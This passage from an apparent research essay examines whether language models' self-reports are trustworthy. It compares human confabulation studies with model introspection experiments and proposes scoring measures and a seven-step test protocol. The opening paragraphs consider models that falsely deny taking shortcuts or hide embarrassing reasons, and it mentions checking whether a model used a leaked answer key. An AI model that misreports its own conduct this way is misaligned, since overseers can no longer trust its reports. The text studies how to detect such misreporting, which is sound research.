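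It is also a mistake to excuse a model's false report because people confabulate too. Johansson's participants explained choices they hadn't made, but they had nothing obvious to gain by pretending not to notice that their choices had been swapped. Their explanations show that false reports can be sincere, but any particular report may still be dishonest. Confabulation is a poor explanation when a model discloses a harmless reason and hides an embarrassing one, or when its reports become accurate as soon as honesty is rewarded.

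If a model falsely denies taking a shortcut, the denial is equally useless to someone who needs to know whether it took one, whether the denial is a mistake or a lie. But the cause affects how much to trust the model's other reports. If the model lacks access to one process, there is little reason to doubt its reports about others. If it lies when the truth would count against it, its other reports are suspect wherever that is also the case.

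## Standards of evidence that follow from the human and model cases

Researchers have to show that a self-report is false before they can call it a lie or a mistake, and they have done so with very different kinds of evidence. The table compares the main cases, using the explanations from the debate about aphantasia: different use of words, mistaken report, hidden process, alternative method, or too narrow a question.

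| Report | What researchers measured | Explanation that fits best | Did an outsider do as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with aphantasia: "I have no images" | Near-normal memory and rotation, but no effect of imagining on rivalry, pupils or sweating | Alternative method, or too narrow a question | Not tested |
| Jane: inner speech 95% of the time | Inner speech in 14% of her sampled moments in the scanner | Mistaken report | Not tested |
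| Shoppers: position made no difference | They chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most | Mistaken report | Yes, in similar experiments |
| People choosing homes: how much each attribute mattered | Weights fitted to 100 choices | Small gap | No (0.63 against 0.80) |
| Claude: "I carried the 1" | Two pathways, with no sign of a carry | Mistaken report, or different use of words | Not tested |
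| GPT-4o: its trained preferences | Weights fitted to its choices | Partly mistaken report | No (0.10 against 0.54) |
| GPT-4o and Llama: their own next answers | Their answers in a separate conversation | Mistaken report | No for short answers, yes for longer tasks |
| Claude: usually, no injected thought | A concept that Lindsey had injected | Hidden process | Impossible from the text alone |

Most of these reports were at least partly mistaken, but researchers had mostly picked questions whose answers they could check. Only the first report is a denial of an experience that nobody can check directly, and it has held up best. The evidence is strongest where researchers created the state themselves, by training a preference or injecting a concept. In three of the eight cases, nobody has tested whether an outsider would have done as well.

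### Holding models to the human standard

Comșa and Shanahan designed their definition to match theories on which people infer their own mental states much as they infer other people's. On these theories, a model that guesses its temperature from its own text is doing what a man does when he notices he has snapped at everyone all morning and concludes he is in a bad mood. Comșa and Shanahan don't claim the theories are right about people. But if the theories are right, anyone who demands that models have more direct access to their own states is asking for something people lack.

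In *Introspective Machines*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) reject five objections to machine introspection: that the training data offers no direct route to self-knowledge, that a model's knowledge is static while mental states change, that reinforcement learning distorts self-reports, that models deny having inner experience, and that they only mimic language. They also suggest that models could come to introspect more reliably than people, because their skill at recognising patterns may give them better theories of mind.

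The human standard makes most sense where people and models face similar questions. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers favoured stockings on the right without knowing it. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Turpin and colleagues found that models favoured the first answer to a multiple-choice question when the correct answer came first in every example in the prompt. People, like models, often fail to acknowledge what influenced them, according to the same survey. Anyone who wouldn't call the shoppers dishonest needs more evidence than an unmentioned influence to call a model dishonest.

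But models don't always do well by the human standard. Song and colleagues tested the temperature guess on two OpenAI models and two Gemini models. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The researchers varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and sometimes asked for a "factual" or "crazy" sentence. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "low" after a factual sentence and "high" after a crazy one. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models' temperatures, and no better than chance. They seem to have treated the style they were asked for as evidence of their temperature, much as if a person told a joke on request and concluded from it that they were in a good mood.

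Cappelen and Dever's prediction has a similar problem. A better theory of mind helps a model introspect only if it describes the model's own kind of mind. When Claude says it adds by carrying the 1, it describes how schoolchildren add, not how it does. Models could learn a better theory of themselves from research about models, but recent models still underestimate their abilities, apparently because they rely on what they have read about older ones.

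### Asking more of models than of people

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) warns against taking models' apparent self-awareness at face value, because models have vast memories and were trained on a large share of human writing. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, also consider current self-reports unreliable, partly because they often just reflect what a person would say.

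This can look like a double standard. A likelihood ratio shows why it need not be one:

$$\text{strength of a report} = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{state present})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{state absent})}$$

Suppose 90% of people with a headache say they have one when asked, and 5% of people without one say the same. People are then 18 times as likely to report a headache when they have one, so the report is good evidence. Suppose also that a model solving a puzzle about shapes would say "I pictured the shape" 90% of the time if it had something like a picture, and 80% of the time if it didn't, because people who solve these puzzles often write that. The model is only about 1.1 times as likely to say this when it has something like a picture, so its report is almost no evidence. The same standard of proof applies to both reports, but the model's report needs extra controls to meet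 it. One such control is to train a model on random preferences and ask it what they are, because it can't find the right answer by imitating what people write.

In *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, Shiller adds that a model may have no reason to connect the word "I" with itself. Nearly all the first-person text it learned from was about someone else. When continuing a Reddit thread in which a user describes their mental images, a model's own states would be irrelevant, and a chat between a user and an assistant looks much like such a thread. A model might therefore be able to introspect but not use that ability when it writes the assistant's lines. If so, we should be as suspicious of a model's denials as of its claims.

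Shiller also suggests a simpler explanation for some accurate reports. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-takers. A single description of the assistant's character, like the stored fact that Prometheus dislikes noisy hotels, could cause both the choices and the reports.

Singh and colleagues set the strictest standard, requiring evidence of both privileged access and a second-order representation. The results on GPT-4o's trained preferences largely meet the first requirement, at least when the comparison is with an outsider who sees only one conversation. No result in the table, for models or humans, clearly meets the second. For example, nobody looked for a second-order representation in the people who chose homes. If the lack of such evidence is a reason to withhold the word "introspection" from models, it is also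 a reason to withhold it from those people until someone runs a better experiment.

Singh and colleagues' best reply is that researchers can realistically ask for more evidence about models, because they can observe everything a model computes but have to infer how people's minds work from behaviour. They list three signs that an internal feature represents the model's own processing. A feature that means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the network should use it, for instance to make the model hedge its answers. Researchers should also be able to separate the feature's meaning from whatever triggers it. If unusually large activations trigger it, they can test it with large activations that occur without an injection, and with injections that leave the activations at a normal size.

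Perez and Long propose making models' self-reports more trustworthy by training models to answer many questions about themselves that have known answers, while limiting incentives that bias the reports. They hope this skill would carry over to questions that nobody can check, such as whether a model has experiences that matter morally. Comșa and Shanahan object that this could produce evidence for a "mysterious" faculty without showing what connects a model's states to its reports. Early results are not encouraging, because the reporting skills that Tang and colleagues and Geiping taught their models carried over little or not at all.

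### Testing models in their own terms

Human words may not fit a model's states. The philosophers Kammerer and Frankish therefore define introspection broadly, as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan asked about temperature partly because it has no direct human equivalent, so a model couldn't answer by copying what people say about themselves.

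But a question in a model's own terms can still be a poor test of what it knows about itself. Laine and colleagues asked models how many tokens a string of text contained, which seems like one of the simplest things a model could know about its own processing. The best model, GPT-4, was right only 12% of the time. Shiller, who at first found this damning, now thinks that counting tokens is hard for a network. A model gets information about earlier tokens through attention, which returns a weighted average, not a count. Attending to the separate pieces of a word is also of little use once the last piece has made the meaning clear.

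Definitions of introspection can also be too broad. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects that a definition based on self-monitoring covers many self-regulating systems that nobody thinks introspect. Zakharova also argues that introspection rules out mistakes about whose state is being described. Someone who feels a pain may describe it badly, but can't mistake it for someone else's. A model that estimates its sampling temperature from text can make that mistake, because the text could have come from another model. The models that Lederman and Mahowald tested may have made it when they reported that someone had injected a thought into a different model.

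Zakharova also objects that models lack a lasting subject who could know its own mind, since different computers may handle different steps of a conversation. This is a serious problem for a claim like "I have always disliked noise", but it matters less for a report about a single computation. Comșa and Shanahan reduce the problem by having the model write the text and the report in one response.

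The right definition of introspection depends partly on what the model's report is for. A company that wants to know whether its model used a leaked answer key needs a report that is more reliable than other methods requiring the same effort, which is roughly the standard Song and colleagues set. The company doesn't need the model to have a second-order representation. Someone who wants to use reports as evidence of experiences, as Perez and Long hope to, has more reason to require a second-order representation, because a simple rule that responds to large activations could also produce reliable reports. For either purpose, the tester has to rule out imitation and guessing.

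### Finding errors when nobody can measure the state

When a person says they have no mental images and their behaviour suggests otherwise, nobody can settle the matter by looking for the images. Some philosophers conclude that scientists can't detect errors of this kind. Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, disagrees and answers two of their arguments. One is that scientists trust objective signs of experience only because the signs agree with people's reports, so they can't use the signs to overrule the reports. The other is that when signs and reports conflict, siding with either would be arbitrary, like choosing between two equally reliable friends who disagree about whether it is raining.

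Mckilliam replies that a measure can correct the reports that first made people trust it, and uses thermometers as an example. People came to trust thermometers because the readings matched how hot or cold things felt. Suppose one bucket of water feels much warmer than another, but a thermometer shows the same temperature for both. Feelings and readings match so often elsewhere that they almost certainly have a common cause. If nobody can find anything wrong with the thermometer, the best explanation is that the feeling is wrong.

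Mckilliam calls this the natural kind method because researchers use several imperfect signs to look for a real regularity in nature. For introspection, they first treat people's reports as a fallible guide. They then look for behaviour and bodily or brain responses that go with the reports so regularly that a shared mechanism is the best explanation. When a report conflicts with the other evidence, they use signs of that mechanism to decide which to believe.

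The signs of imagery found so far include effects on binocular rivalry, sweating and pupil size. If a woman reports vivid images but shows none of these effects, and researchers find no fault in the tests, she is probably mistaken about her images. The effects might be unrelated to imagery, but then their link with other people's reports would be unexplained.

The opposite case, a man who denies having images but shows all three effects, is harder to judge. He may be mistaken, or he may have unconscious images. Mckilliam points out that if the second explanation is right, there should be a group of people who have only unconscious images, and their brains and behaviour should differ from everyone else's. If a thorough search finds no such group, the man is probably mistaken. If the group exists and he has its characteristics, his report can be accepted. There isn't yet enough evidence to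 say whether the group exists.

The method is only as reliable as the signs it uses. The psychologist Joel Pearson co-wrote all three studies that Mckilliam cites for these effects in aphantasia, so replications by other teams would strengthen the argument.

Researchers can't apply the method to models in quite the same way, because it assumes that reports are a fair guide, which is in doubt for models. They can instead start with states they have trained or planted, look for an internal sign that accompanies accurate reports, and then check for that sign when they can't check the report. The similarity measure that Atkinson and colleagues developed for trained preferences is a first attempt. It would help with reports of pain, for example, only if the same mechanism produced reports of pain and of trained preferences, and Lindsey thinks that models have several mechanisms.

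### Scoring the report apart from the ability

Suppose one model reports an injected thought on 60% of the trials with an injection and another on only 20%. The first seems better, unless it also reports one on 50% of the trials without an injection and the second does so on only 1%. The measure $d'$, which Pounder and colleagues used to score imagined songs, takes both rates into account:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

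Here $z$ is again a distance along a bell curve, and the two models' scores are

$$z(0.20) - z(0.01) = -0.84 + 2.33 \approx 1.5$$

$$z(0.60) - z(0.50) = 0.25 - 0 = 0.25$$

The model that rarely says "yes" is much better at telling the trials apart. It is 20 times as likely to say "yes" after an injection as without one, whereas the other model is only 1.2 times as likely. But a "no" from this first model is still weak evidence that there was no injection, because it says "no" on 80% of the trials with one.

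Claude named the injected concept on about 20% of trials and raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. We can't calculate an exact $d'$ from these results, because $z(0)$ is infinite, but it would be about 1.5 if the true false-alarm rate was 1% and about 1.0 if it was 3%. Lindsey counted only answers that also named the concept, so Claude's score for detection alone may have been higher.

The result also depends on what counts as a false alarm. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B reported an injection on 35.8% of trials with an injection and 19.6% of trials with no intervention, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.5. But it also reported an injection on 32.9% of trials where it was merely prompted to be obsessed with a concept. If those reports are counted as the false alarms instead, $d'$ falls to about 0.1.

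A tester may want to know how well a subject's confidence in its answers tracks whether they are right. Comparing confidence after right and wrong answers favours subjects who are better at the task, because stronger evidence makes both the answers and the confidence more reliable. The psychologists Maniscalco and Lau developed a measure, meta-$d'$, that corrects for this.

An ideal subject judges which of two tilts was shown, and bases both the answer and the confidence in it on the same internal evidence. With a $d'$ of 1, the subject would be right 69% of the time. Under one rule for when to feel confident, the subject would be confident on 72% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. With a $d'$ of 2, the subject would be right 84% of the time and, under the same rule, confident on 82% of the right answers and 42% of the wrong ones.

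Now suppose a real person has a $d'$ of 2 but is confident on 72% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. That is the ideal pattern for a $d'$ of 1, so the person's meta-$d'$ is 1. The ratio meta-$d'/d'$ is 0.5, which means some of the information behind the answers did not reach the confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means none was lost. A ratio above 1 means the confidence ratings drew on information that the answers did not, as when someone realises just after answering that they pressed the wrong button.

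The ratio lets researchers compare a person with a model that is much better or worse at the task. It requires tasks with right and wrong answers, so it can't be used to score a report like "I have no images". A high ratio also doesn't show that a subject has second-order representations, because the ideal subject scores 1 just by using the same evidence twice. Singh and colleagues make the same point about confidence in general.

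### A test protocol

The errors in these cases suggest seven steps for testing a self-report.

1. Ask about a specific event. Jane's claim about her life in general was far from her own samples. For a model, this means asking about the sum it has just done, not how it usually adds.

2. Check what the question measures. The VVIQ doesn't measure a bare sense of layout. In the version of Singh and colleagues' test with two possible answers, Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought on 10.9% of trials with an injection, but on 48.5% of trials where only the prompt had pushed it towards a concept. Whatever led Gemma to say "yes", it wasn't specific to injections.

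3. Put the same questions to outside observers. This control showed that people know more about their own choices than observers do, and that small classifiers could match models that seemed to read their own activations. Tang and colleagues suggest training a different model to predict the first one's responses. Another model may do worse only because its activations use a different format, an objection that Singh and colleagues raise against some earlier evidence of privileged access. A tester should therefore also use a classifier that sees only the input and, if possible, a near twin of the model.

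4. Change the state and see whether the report changes with it. Tang and colleagues' models often failed this test, although their reports on new text were accurate. For people, a subtle cue could shift the preference they report on. Outsiders usually can't overwrite a closed model's activations, but they can sometimes retrain it, as Plunkett and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

5. Count false positives. The explanatory document that helped Qwen detect injections led Llama 3.3 70B to report one on almost every trial where there was none. The test needs many trials without the state, including some that resemble it.

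6. Vary the wording and the incentives. Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result with only one of the two prompts that Singh and colleagues tried. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also wrote a document about the history of introspection in psychology, which doesn't explain how a model could access its own states. Comparing such a document with the explanatory one can show whether a model needs the explanation or just a mention of the topic. A tester should choose the wordings in advance, since picking the most successful one afterwards exaggerates the result. Comparing answers when an admission is costly with answers when honesty pays helps to separate concealment from lack of access.

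7. Report each domain separately, beside the spread of human scores. GPT-4o could sometimes predict a letter in its next answer, but not how long a response would be, and an average of the two would describe neither. People's accuracy about their own preferences ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, so a model that scores below the human average may still do better than many people.
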